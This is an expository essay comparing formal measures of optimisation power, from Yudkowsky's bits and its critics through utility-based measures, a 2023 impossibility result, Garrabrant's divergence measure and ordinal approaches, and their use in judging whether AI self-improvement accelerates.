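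This makes the measure well defined, but it mixes skill with resources. A program that tests N random options and keeps the best scores roughly log<sub>2</sub>(N) bits, so running the same program on a computer a thousand times as fast would add about 10 bits. Armstrong was happy with this, because he thought the measure should describe how powerful a system is in its actual circumstances. By his account, an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. That may be right for judging danger, but it is a serious drawback for studying self-improvement, because a system that somebody moves to a bigger computer can gain as many bits as one that has invented a better algorithm.

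### Making the outcome space larger

Tyler also complained that the score depends heavily on how many outcomes the scorer chooses to include. Armstrong illustrated this with an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible outcomes and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66.4 bits for printing the same 0.

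Phil Goetz, another commenter, gave a more general version. Suppose the task is to find the point closest to the centre of a space. The scorer can raise the score for finding the centre by extending the space or adding dimensions to it, without making the problem any harder.

When the space of outcomes is infinite, very different outcomes can get the same score. If an agent prefers larger numbers and can choose any whole number, then a million, a billion and a trillion all score zero, because almost every whole number is larger.

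These examples matter less when the scorer compares systems within one fixed space. Suppose a clumsier agent prints 7 instead of 0. It scores 30.2 bits on the small printer and 63.4 on the large one, 3 bits less than the better agent in each case. The gap stays the same because adding many terrible outcomes raises the score of every decent outcome by the same amount.

In percentage terms, however, going from 7 to 0 raises the score by about 10 per cent on the small printer and by less than 5 per cent on the large one. Whether a system's optimisation power grows exponentially can therefore depend on how many terrible outcomes the scorer included. Anyone using bits to study acceleration would have to compare gains in bits rather than percentage growth.

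Yudkowsky also suggests dealing with the size of the space by giving outcomes unequal baseline probabilities. Outcomes a searcher would try first could get more weight, so finding them earns less credit. He warns that whoever chooses these weights brings their own intelligence into the problem.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments on *Optimization* that the size of a target is a poor measure of how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, since the searcher only has to keep moving in whichever direction improves the result. Even a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope to follow or the slope leads the wrong way.

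A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. No known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly. Suppose each problem has one correct answer, a string of 100 ones and zeros. A pocket calculator that solves the subtraction problem and a machine that solves the satisfiability problem both score 100 bits, though the second machine would be a major achievement.

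A harder problem can score lower than an easier one. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which Yudkowsky published in October 2008, a reader called Toby proposed two tasks, each of which involves writing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so a correct answer scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce it. In the second, the digits have to form a music file that sounds nice. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but a program that could write good songs would be far more impressive.

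Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy only because people see the solution at once. A mind that could only submit complete strings to a black box and learn whether they passed would find the alternating task harder, because fewer strings pass. Another commenter answered that this changes the problem. If the solver could also learn how close each string was to passing, the alternating string would again be the easier one. So the difficulty depends on the available feedback, which a count of correct answers leaves out.

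He also distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: how hard a problem feels, how much optimisation a solution involves, and how much intelligence went into finding it. A problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another, so he measures the result against random selection instead of anyone's effort. He considers judging a space by how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it, but sees no absolute standard for that either.

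Legg was not persuaded, because he had understood Yudkowsky to be proposing a way to measure the power of a *mind*, and very simple algorithms on modest hardware could get enormous scores. In his view, only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny the problem. According to these theorems, all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. They do little to answer Legg's objection, because the problems people care about usually have structure that a good method can exploit.

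Yudkowsky's distinctions make the measure coherent as a description of results, but Legg is right that it doesn't measure the ability to solve hard problems. A system could make a huge advance, from solving subtraction problems to solving satisfiability problems, without gaining any bits.

### Many bits for little value

Armstrong's own objection in *How to measure optimisation power* was that bits measure how hard it would be to find a solution by luck, not how good the solution is. An AI might find a solution that scores ten thousand bits higher than the best human one but is only slightly better. He did not think anyone should be afraid of such an AI.

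Two commenters attributed this to the problem rather than the measure. One imagined a task in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. An AI that supplies those extra bits has optimised well, but the task leaves it almost nothing to gain.

That reply works if the question is how precisely a system can hit its target, but not if the question is how much the system can change, which is what people who worry about an intelligence explosion usually want to know. A large effect can also earn a low score. Yudkowsky describes a switch that decides whether the world survives. If it is equally likely to be on or off, setting it correctly earns one bit, the same as getting heads on a coin that nobody cares about. Measures that use a utility function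 are meant to count the size of the gain.

### Uncertain outcomes

In the cases so far, the system produces one definite outcome. Armstrong also asked how to score a system with a 50 per cent chance of getting X7 and a 50 per cent chance of getting X4.

The obvious method is to average the two scores, 3 bits and 1 bit, which gives 2 bits. A system that is certain to get X6 also scores 2 bits, so the two should be about equally good. Whether they are depends on the utilities:

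- If X4, X6 and X7 are worth 4, 6 and 7, the gamble is worth 5.5 on average, slightly less than X6.
- If X7 is worth ten trillion instead, the gamble is vastly better than X6.
- If X6 is then worth ten trillion minus one, it is almost twice as good as the gamble.

The order of the eight outcomes is the same in all these cases, so the scores never change.

Scoring the gamble as an entropy (a physicist's measure of disorder) also fails. The rule for entropy would add one bit for the uncertainty about which outcome occurs, so the gamble would score 3 bits. That is as much as getting X7 for certain, even though half the time the gamble leads to something worse.

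Armstrong then tried counting every possible gamble as a separate outcome. There are infinitely many gambles, and "X7 for certain" is a single point among them with a baseline probability of zero, so its score is infinite. If the scorer still averages over the possible results, any gamble with a nonzero chance of X7 also scores infinity. Armstrong's example is a gamble with a 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> chance of X7 that otherwise gives X0, the worst outcome.

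One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed ranking the gambles by their average utility and scoring each one by the fraction of gambles that do at least as well. This never places a worse gamble above a better one. Certainty of X7 still gets an infinite score, but the reader pointed out that nobody achieves complete certainty in practice. Yudkowsky suggests a similar method for plans, ranking each one among all possible plans by expected utility. Both methods need a utility function and a baseline distribution over gambles or plans, as well as one over outcomes. The original measure uses only an ordering and has no consistent way to score uncertain results.

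### The world without the system

All of these calculations rely on a baseline distribution. Yudkowsky describes it only as "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities" and leaves open how to find those probabilities.

In the delivery example, the program scores 3 bits for the quickest route when compared with the driver who chooses at random, but only 1 bit when compared with the driver who knows the town. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses this kind of difference to explain why many people said that AI had made no progress. They compared programs with the solutions that were obvious to a human, so a program could be far better than random noise and still look stupid to them.

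Armstrong found a deeper difficulty, which is that an outcome is a complete state of the world, including whether the system exists. If a system always brings about X6, no world that contains it can end in X5. Only worlds without the system have some probability of ending in X5, and those are different outcomes. Comparing the two sets of worlds requires *coarse-graining*, or ignoring certain details so that different worlds count as the same outcome. For the van, the scorer can look at the route and ignore whether a computer was running. But if a system rebuilt the town's road network, none of the new routes would correspond to an old one. The larger a system's effects, the harder it is to match the world with the system to a world without it.

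A reader suggested scoring the system's outputs instead of the final states of the world. This avoids the matching problem, and a baseline such as random keystrokes is easy to define. But almost all random keystrokes are gibberish, so any program that produced readable text would get a large score. The outputs also have to be ranked by their effects on the world, so part of the difficulty remains.

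The AI safety researcher Abram Demski defines the baseline from the observer's point of view. He starts with another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that they will arrive. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three options each, and only one sequence of turns gets to the airport in time, the friend scores about 16 bits.

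Demski points out that this baseline does not match what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky may think that every turn is equally likely, but he expects to reach the airport whichever turns the friend takes, because he knows the friend is trying to get there. Using his real beliefs as the baseline would give the friend a score of nearly zero. To get 16 bits, he has to ignore the friend's destination while keeping everything else he knows about the city. Demski suspects that an exact procedure for this would itself need some way to detect agents. He therefore sees the measure as a check on a system already identified as an agent, and doubts that it could find one.

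For AI systems, the baseline also changes over time. If a company withdrew its newest model, its customers would probably go back to the previous one or switch to a competitor's. Against that baseline, the new model gets credit only for the difference it makes compared with those alternatives, so its score would fall as soon as a competitor matched it, even if the model hadn't changed.

### Dividing by the resources used

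Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence divides bits by resources, so exhaustive search should score lower because it uses enormous resources. His full phrase is "efficient cross-domain optimization", because he also wants a system to do well on many kinds of problem. In the summary given by *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the scorer can also divide by the optimisation that went into making the system.

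Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing bits by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky mostly agreed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he calls the method "very naive" and gives an example in which one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thinks the second is probably much better designed.

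Comparing the two minds with random search shows how large the difference is. If testing an option took a single operation, blind guessing would achieve about 40 bits with a trillion operations and about 41 with two trillion. The first mind is no better than this idealised guesser, while the second beats it by 39 bits. Dividing bits by operations hides this difference because the number of guesses needed doubles with each additional bit.

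Dividing bits by the resources used also rewards systems for doing almost nothing. With many finely ranked outcomes, a single random guess scores 1.44 bits on average. A million guesses score about 21 bits, or 0.00002 bits per guess. By this standard, a program that guesses once and stops is about 70,000 times as intelligent as one that makes a million guesses. Subtracting the bits that blind search would achieve with the same resources works better in both cases. But it would still give a pocket calculator a high score, because blind search is very unlikely to find the answer to a long subtraction.

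Hanson instead proposed a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. Researchers could then ask how much more a system achieves with a little more memory or time. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be much less naive, since it still divides extra output by extra resources.

Resources also come in different kinds, so adding memory and processing time together requires an exchange rate between them. Economists can use market prices, but Yudkowsky thought that this merely leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and an AI might value the same resources very differently. If it prefers two extra processors to one extra unit of memory, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the memory is really worth less or the AI is just bad at using it.

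Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, in which one system counts as more intelligent than another if it performs better with the same resources. He was confident, for instance, that human engineers would produce far better designs than evolution if they had 3.85 billion years and as many experiments. But some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way, because one program may perform better with an hour of computing time and the other with a month. Even when two systems can be ranked, the ranking doesn't measure how far ahead one is, so it can't be used to tell whether progress is speeding up.

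### The best of N random options

A reader of Armstrong's critique proposed a different repair, which treats the system as if it had generated N random options and chosen the best one. The scorer then finds the value of N that would best explain the result.

Let u be the fraction of random options that are worse than the result. If there are many finely ranked options, the best of N random tries has a probability density of Nu<sup>N−1</sup> at u. For a given u, this density is largest when N is −1/ln(u). So if a result beats 99.9 per cent of random options, the best estimate of N is almost exactly 1,000. Yudkowsky's formula gives 9.97 bits for the same result, which also corresponds to 1,000 random tries.

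For a single result, the two methods therefore agree, but the new one also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Any N between about 230 and 2,700 (7.9 to 11.4 bits) makes the result at least half as likely as the best estimate does, so one impressive result gives only a rough estimate of a system's power.

Several results can be combined into one estimate, at least if they come from separate problems of the same kind. Suppose a system beats 99.9 per cent of options on one problem, 99.95 per cent on another and 99 per cent on a third. The single N that best fits all three results is about 260. The third result lowers the estimate a lot, because a system that chose the best of 1,000 options would rarely do so poorly.

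This method still needs a baseline distribution to draw the random options from, and it still makes a calculator doing subtraction look as though it has tried an astronomical number of answers. The reader who proposed it also worried that most people would find the calculations too awkward to use in an argument.

### Scoring a system that improves itself

Suppose an AI system repeatedly improves itself, and researchers score each version on Armstrong's eight outcomes. The first version gets X4, the second X6 and the third X7, so they score 1, 2 and 3 bits. Every later version also gets X7 and scores 3 bits, the maximum, even if it is a thousand times as fast or can do things nobody had imagined. Researchers who looked only at the scores would conclude that self-improvement had stopped.

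Real tasks have such ceilings too. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky mentioned a program that plays provably perfect checkers from the normal starting position. No later system, however intelligent, can get better results against a perfect opponent.

Dividing the score by the resources used would let it keep rising after it reaches the ceiling. If one version takes ten seconds to get X7 and the next takes one, the bits per second go up tenfold. But this measures only how efficiently the system solves a problem it has already mastered. It doesn't measure whether newer versions can solve problems that older ones couldn't, which matters most for designing a better AI.

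Researchers could instead let the outcome space grow with the system. A commenter called Roko argued in 2008 that a technological singularity would require this, since the people who start one cannot describe everything it might produce. He compared them to three-year-olds, who cannot state most of what they will value as adults. Yudkowsky answered that a more intelligent system usually finds new routes to the same goals. People still want lit homes, for example, but they now light them with geothermal energy from miles underground, which candle makers never suspected was there.

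Yudkowsky's answer shows that a fixed goal can cover new methods, but it doesn't remove the ceiling, because there is a limit to how well a home can be lit. A growing outcome space also makes versions difficult to compare. Suppose the fourth version discovers eight new outcomes, all better than X7, and achieves the best of them. Among sixteen equally likely outcomes, this scores 4 bits. If the third version keeps its old score of 3 bits, the improvement is 1 bit. But in the larger space, nine of the sixteen outcomes are at least as good as X7, so the third version should score only 0.83 bits, and the improvement is 3.17 bits. A test for acceleration has to establish the size of the latest gain, which depends on which space the researchers use to score the older version.

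Using each version as the baseline for the next would avoid having to imagine a world without AI. The reader who suggested the best-of-N method considered such a chain, but warned that the steps might not combine properly. Suppose the second version in Armstrong's example gets X6 in 99 per cent of cases and X7 in the rest, and the third always gets X7. The third version scores 6.6 bits against the second, which got X7 only once in a hundred attempts, but just 3 bits against random choice. If the second version had never got X7, the third's score against it would be infinite. Adding up the steps would therefore produce a much higher total than measuring the whole improvement at once.

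A large enough fixed space would put the ceiling out of reach. The possible arrangements of the atoms in a car would be large enough, but nobody can count how many are at least as good as a given design. Yudkowsky accepts that exact scores can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems, and regards the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. One such method is to sample random outcomes, but it works only for low scores. Checking a score of 50 bits would take about 10<sup>15</sup> random outcomes, and a laboratory testing a thousand per second would need about 36,000 years.

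## Measures that use utilities, and why the requirements conflict

Yudkowsky's bits depend only on a ranking, so they ignore how much better one outcome is than another. Several people have tried to fix this by using a utility function instead, but in August 2023 researchers found that any measure meeting six plausible requirements is *expected utility* in different units. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

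### The hope for a theory like Shannon's

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from May 2023, takes Claude Shannon's theory of information as its model. "Information" was a vague word until Shannon gave it a unit, the bit, that works for every kind of message. In his theory, a less probable message carries more information, and the average information over all possible messages is called entropy. The researchers hoped to find an equally universal unit for optimisation.

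In this set-up, each action a system can take leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. The distribution the system achieves is q, the default distribution (the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure) is p, and the utility function is u.

Suppose a delivery program can choose among four routes, A, B, C and D, which save 0, 10, 50 and 60 minutes. Each route's utility is the number of minutes it saves. Without the program, the driver picks at random and saves 30 minutes on average. A *careful plan* always takes route C and saves 50 minutes. A *risky plan* takes route D three times out of four but otherwise ends up on route A, so it saves 45 minutes on average.

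Yudkowsky's method gives the careful plan 1 bit and the risky plan an average of 1.5 bits, even though the risky plan saves less time. A measure that uses utilities can correct this mistake, but it creates another problem.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising expected utility. Their theorem fixes the utility function only up to its scale and zero point. Converting minutes to hours, or adding 100 to every utility, changes none of the choices, so a good measure should give the same score whichever version of the function is used. Only ratios of differences in utility stay the same under both changes. For example, the step from route B to route C is worth four times as much as the step from A to B in every version.

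### Measuring utility from the worst outcome

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* adapts Yudkowsky's formula by replacing shares of probability with shares of expected utility. It measures each utility from the worst outcome w, which makes the score immune to changes of scale and starting point. The score for an outcome x is

bits = log<sub>2</sub>(T / T<sub>x</sub>)

where T is the sum of p(y) × (u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes y, and T<sub>x</sub> is the same sum over only those outcomes that are at least as good as x.

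For the four routes, T is 30. Route D contributes 15 of this, so it scores 1 bit. Routes C and D together contribute 27.5, so C scores 0.13 bits. The risky plan averages 0.75 bits and still beats the careful one.

The researchers wanted the middle of three outcomes to score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Their formula does not achieve this, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to T and so the next one up always scores zero. Route B, for example, would score zero even if it saved 49 minutes.

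They rejected the formula for a different reason: it depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose the scorer adds a fifth route that loses a million minutes and has no chance of occurring. This raises the scores, from 1 bit to almost 2 for route D and from 0.13 to almost 1 for route C, although *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. The scores rise because the differences between the real routes are negligible compared with a million minutes, so the formula gives almost the same scores as Yudkowsky's. The objection is still justified, because an outcome that never happens should not affect the score.

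### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility with bits in another way. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, as Morse code uses one dot for the common letter "e" and four symbols for "q". Wentworth chooses a code that would be efficient if good outcomes were probable, so a system that improves the world also shortens the world's description in that code. For someone who wants a house, a finished house could have a short description and a pile of timber a long one.

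In base two, the code assigns outcome x the probability 2<sup>u(x)</sup> divided by the sum of 2<sup>u(y)</sup> over all outcomes y. The number of bits needed to describe x is a constant minus u(x), so minimising the average description length is the same as maximising expected utility.

The careful plan saves 20 bits compared with the default and the risky plan saves 15, the same numbers as their gains in minutes. If the scorer measures utility in hours, the careful plan saves only a third of a bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that this is not a useful way to measure optimisation power, because rescaling the utilities rescales the bits by the same factor. Wentworth had noted that each utility function corresponds to a whole family of codes, one for each scale. The choice of scale matters less for his aim, which was to understand goals in terms of information.

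### Measuring growth relative to the current level

Alex Altair had tried to define optimisation power at each moment in time in *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). He wanted it to be positive whenever expected utility was rising and negative whenever it was falling. He also wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, because he thought that optimisation processes naturally improve themselves. He tentatively proposed

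power = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign. Without them, a system whose expected utility was negative and falling would have positive power. Altair disliked this fix, and also disliked that the formula is undefined when expected utility is zero.

For a single action, the equivalent is the gain in expected utility divided by the default's expected utility. The careful plan scores 20/30 = 0.67 and the risky plan 0.5. But if the scorer adds 100 to every utility, the careful plan scores 20/130 = 0.15. Altair defended his formula by arguing that utility may have a natural zero, since a process with no resources cannot pursue any goal. That may be true for a goal such as gathering resources, but saving time on a delivery has no natural zero.

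The commenter AlexMennen disagreed that constant power should produce exponential growth. He thought it should produce slower growth, and that growth should be exponential only if power itself grows exponentially. He suggested defining power as the rate of change of expected utility. If expected utility grows by 10 per cent every year, the system's power is constant on Altair's definition but grows by 10 per cent a year on AlexMennen's. The two definitions therefore give different answers about whether the system is becoming more powerful, even for the same results. Anyone using Altair's definition to study recursive self-improvement would be assuming part of the answer.

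The same commenter suggested dividing a gain in expected utility by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the expected utilities of the system's options. A similar measure divides the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution, which is 25.5 minutes for the four routes. The careful plan then scores 0.78 and the risky plan 0.59. Changing the scale or starting point of the utilities doesn't affect these scores, nor does adding an impossible outcome. But if the default is almost certain to produce a particular result, the standard deviation is tiny and even a trivial gain gets a very large score.

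| Measure | Careful plan | Risky plan | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 1 | 1.5 | Ignores the size of gains |
| Bits relative to the worst outcome | 0.13 | 0.75 | An impossible outcome |
| Description length, utility in minutes | 20 | 15 | The scale |
| Altair's measure | 0.67 | 0.5 | The starting point |
| Standard deviations | 0.78 | 0.59 | A default with little spread |

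### The formal requirements

A 7 August 2023 follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* turned these complaints into formal requirements. OP(p, q, u) is the optimisation power of a system that changes the default distribution p into q, and E<sub>q</sub>(u) is expected utility under q. The requirements apply to all distributions p, q and r over a finite set of outcomes.

1. *Continuity.* A sufficiently small change in p, q or u changes OP only slightly.
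2. *Invariance under scaling.* OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every positive number α.
3. *Invariance under translation.* OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every number β.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If E<sub>q</sub>(u) = E<sub>p</sub>(u), then OP(p, q, u) = 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* If E<sub>q</sub>(u) > E<sub>r</sub>(u), then OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u).
6. *Convex-linearity.* For every λ between 0 and 1, OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u).

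Under convex-linearity, a plan that tosses a coin to choose between q and r gets the average of their scores. The scorer can therefore rate individual outcomes and average the ratings, just as entropy is the average information in a message.

The researchers also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird". They meant that it should offer insights that expected utility does not, and that details like an impossible outcome should not distort it. They did not formalise this requirement.

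The requirements can hold together only for utility functions that distinguish at least two outcomes, a restriction the follow-up does not mention. If u gives every outcome the same utility, all plans have the same expected utility and must score zero. Any other utility function can be scaled down until it is arbitrarily close to constant, and requirement 2 keeps its scores unchanged. The scores would then have to jump to zero when the function becomes constant, which breaks continuity.

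### The proof

With that exception, a measure meets the six requirements only if it has the form

OP(p, q, u) = s × (E<sub>q</sub>(u) − E<sub>p</sub>(u))

where s is a positive number that may depend on p and u but not on q. The published proof relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The following version needs only elementary steps.

1. *Score the outcomes one at a time.* Fix p and u, and let v(x) be the score for getting outcome x with certainty. By convex-linearity, the score of any plan is the average of v(x) over its possible outcomes. None of these scores can be infinite, because then gambles with different expected utilities would all score infinity, which monotonicity forbids.

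2. *Show that equal expected utility means an equal score.* Suppose two plans have the same expected utility but one scores higher. Change the higher-scoring plan so that it has a tiny chance of producing the worst outcome instead. Its expected utility is now lower than the other plan's, so by monotonicity its score must be lower too. But by convex-linearity, a tiny change in probability changes the score only slightly, so it cannot close the gap. The plans must have had equal scores to begin with. (If both plans can produce only the worst outcome, give the lower-scoring one a tiny chance of the best outcome instead.)

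3. *Show that scores follow utilities in a straight line.* Route C is worth the same as a gamble with a 5/6 chance of route D and a 1/6 chance of route A, since both save 50 minutes on average. By step 2 they have the same score, so v(C) must lie 5/6 of the way from v(A) to v(D). The same reasoning places every other outcome, so v(x) = s × u(x) + c for some numbers s and c. Because the best outcome must score more than the worst, s is positive.

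4. *Find the starting point.* By requirement 4, the default itself scores zero. This means that s × E<sub>p</sub>(u) + c = 0, so c = −s × E<sub>p</sub>(u). Substituting this into the average score gives the formula.

5. *Deal with changes of units.* Converting minutes to hours divides the gain by 60, so s must become 60 times as large to keep the score the same. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the gain alone, so s must not change. By continuity, s cannot jump when p or u changes slightly.

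Conversely, any formula of this kind meets all six requirements if s behaves as step 5 describes. For example, s can be 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities, which gives the careful plan a score of 20/60 = 1/3. The standard-deviation measure also has this form, as long as the default has some spread.

The six formal requirements are therefore compatible with one another. The researchers thought it impossible for a measure to meet them and also be interesting, because for a given default and utility function it can only restate the gain in expected utility. They acknowledged that a clever choice of s might still produce an interesting measure, but described their result as "moderately strong evidence" against this.

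### Which requirement to give up

Yudkowsky's bits fail requirements 1, 4 and 5. The risky plan shows why strict monotonicity fails. Continuity fails because of ties. If route B improves until it saves as much time as route C, C's score drops suddenly from 1 bit to 0.42, because B now counts as at least as good as C.

A reader of the follow-up objected to requirements 4 and 5. For example, someone who wants to maximise their income might be able to either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery may be much harder to carry out. A measure of difficulty would have to drop strict monotonicity. The reply was that people may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different quantities, and someone who wants to know whether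 AI systems can solve harder problems than before needs a measure of difficulty.

Another option is to drop invariance under scaling by choosing a scale. This works when something outside the utility function supplies one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does this for a measure of human power based on how well a person could attain each possible goal, rated from 0 to 1. Under its conditions, power is an increasing function F of a sum over all the goals. The conditions also favour reliability, so certainty of one goal and no chance of another counts as more power than a 50 per cent chance of each. Because the conditions don't specify F, they determine only which of two situations gives a person more power, not how much more.

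Another option is to keep all six requirements and accept expected utility as the measure. The researchers wondered whether utility functions might already be the right way to measure optimisation. That would disappoint anyone hoping for a new theory, but expected utility could still be useful for tracking growth.

### Garrabrant's proposal

The follow-up also presents a measure, suggested by Scott Garrabrant, that drops the requirement of convex-linearity. Garrabrant starts with a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from its default, for better or worse. A system's optimisation power is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an equally good result.

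He measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions:

D(p‖p′) = the sum of p(x) × log<sub>2</sub>(p(x)/p′(x)) over all outcomes x

When expected utility rises, the score is the smallest value of D(p‖p′) among all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least E<sub>q</sub>(u).

To score the careful plan, the scorer finds the distribution closest to the default among those that save at least 50 minutes on average. This distribution gives routes A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.063, 0.074, 0.25 and 0.613. Its divergence from the default is 0.61 bits, which is the careful plan's score. The plan's own divergence from the default is infinite, because it rules out routes that the driver might otherwise have taken. Garrabrant's measure counts the extra divergence as wasted effort and gives no credit for it. The risky plan scores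 0.29 bits, so the measure ranks the two plans correctly.

Suppose the driver tosses a coin each morning to decide between following the careful plan and picking a route at random. This saves 40 minutes on average. Convex-linearity would require a score halfway between 0 and 0.61, but Garrabrant's measure gives only 0.12, so the scorer cannot rate each outcome separately and take the average. The measure provides something like Shannon's entropy, but nothing like his information content of a single message.

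A plan that always takes route D scores infinity, because the only distribution that saves 60 minutes on average gives the other routes zero probability. That makes its divergence from the default infinite. For the same reason, any system that is certain to get the best outcome scores infinity, unless that outcome was already certain under the default.

The part of the measure that deals with losses is also flawed. When expected utility falls, the follow-up subtracts the smallest disturbance of the system's result that would restore the default's expected utility. It claims that the whole measure satisfies strict monotonicity, but a counterexample shows that it doesn't. A plan that always takes route B saves 10 minutes and scores −0.74 bits. A plan with a 15 per cent chance of route D that otherwise takes route A saves only 9 minutes on average, yet scores −0.39. The worse plan scores better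 because a smaller disturbance, shifting some of its probability from A to D, is enough to restore the default's expected utility. The fix is to score a loss by the smallest disturbance of the default that would do equally badly, since the score then depends only on expected utility.

### Going back to rankings

Altair later abandoned utilities. His *draft introduction to optimization* uses only a ranking of states and a prior probability for each one, so it doesn't define how bad a state is. He says optimisation happens whenever a system moves up a ranking, whether or not it has goals. He imagines probes landing on a planet full of craters. They all roll to the bottom of the nearest crater, which would surprise an observer who could not see the surface. He argues that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but that a rolling probe makes no choices.

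Rankings remove the problem of scale, but they make it difficult to score a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post from the AI Safety Camp research programme, examines this difficulty. If a process ends, the scorer can use its final state. Otherwise the scorer has to choose a date, and different dates can favour different systems.

Combining the whole history into one score is no easier. A ranking can't be averaged because it only gives the order of the states. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on would make averaging possible, but it would assume, without any reason, that every step up the ranking is equally large. That leaves picking one state from the history, such as the best, the worst or the median.

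Suppose three programs each plan one route a day for three days, and the possible routes, from worst to best, are A, B, C and D. The first program gets D and then A twice, the second gets B every day, and the third gets A, then B, then C. Judging by the best day favours the first program, which reached a peak once. Judging by the worst day favours the second, which was stable, and judging by the final day favours the third, which improved. A scorer could instead require every state to be at least as good as the one before, but this would disqualify a system that accepts a temporary setback for a larger gain later.

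A ranking also usually cannot determine which of two uncertain results is better, as Armstrong's gamble between X4 and X7 showed. It can do so only when one program is at least as likely as the other to reach each level.

Yudkowsky's bits would supply the missing numbers, which the scorer could then add up over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that this turns the problem into maximising a total reward, which the ranking was meant to avoid. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes a "counterfactual" measure for systems that would have moved up the ranking anyway. According to the same critique, using this measure to choose the best system amounts to maximising expected value on a chosen future date. Altair replied in a comment that he never combines states over time, because the value of a later state makes the earlier ones irrelevant. His position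 is consistent, but it means giving up on describing the path a system took, and claims about acceleration are about the shape of that path.

### Tracking growth

Benthall thought that Yudkowsky's bits could not help identify the pace of AI development. In *What is optimization power, formally?* he called Altair's 2012 attempt promising but inconclusive. The 2023 result makes some progress on this problem. If the default and the utility function stay fixed, every measure that meets the six requirements equals the gain in expected utility multiplied by a constant s. Because s cancels out when researchers compare one gain with another, all these measures give the same answer about whether progress is speeding up.

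The utilities can also come from a source other than the growth data. To measure the value of route C, a researcher could ask the delivery firm what chance of getting D, and otherwise A, it would consider as good as getting C for certain. The answers would provide a justified scale, which a ranking lacks.

Other measures can rank systems in the same order and still disagree about acceleration. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an optimiser by a number k, its optimising power, and suggest that recursive self-improvement might raise k. When k is zero, the optimiser leaves the default distribution of outcomes unchanged. As k rises, expected value never falls, and as k approaches infinity, the probability concentrates on the best outcomes. One of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the default probability of each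 outcome x by e<sup>ku(x)</sup> and then rescales the results to sum to one.

The table shows several measures for three versions of the delivery program, each of which saves ten more minutes than the one before. The values of k use a utility scale where A is 0 and D is 1. Garrabrant's measure appears twice, once as he defined it and once with D(p′‖p) in place of D(p‖p′).

| Version | Average minutes saved | Garrabrant's bits | Bits with D(p′‖p) | k |
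|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 60 | Infinite | 2 | Infinite |

Progress is linear when measured in minutes, but it accelerates in every other column. In two of those columns it becomes infinite when the program has only learned to take the best of four routes. Swapping the two distributions changes an infinite score to 2 bits, and the idea of disturbance doesn't determine which order is correct.

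The general definition by Cross and colleagues leaves the scale of k almost entirely open. Replacing k with its square would still satisfy all their conditions, and so would an optimiser that jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as k rises above zero. This does not affect their own results, because those concern what happens as k grows without limit. They show, for instance, that if people regard no state of a finite world as perfect, a safety test that lets an AI's values differ from human values in even one state could pass an AI that would eventually drive human value to its minimum. But k cannot measure how fast a system is improving unless somebody specifies the optimiser and the utility scale.

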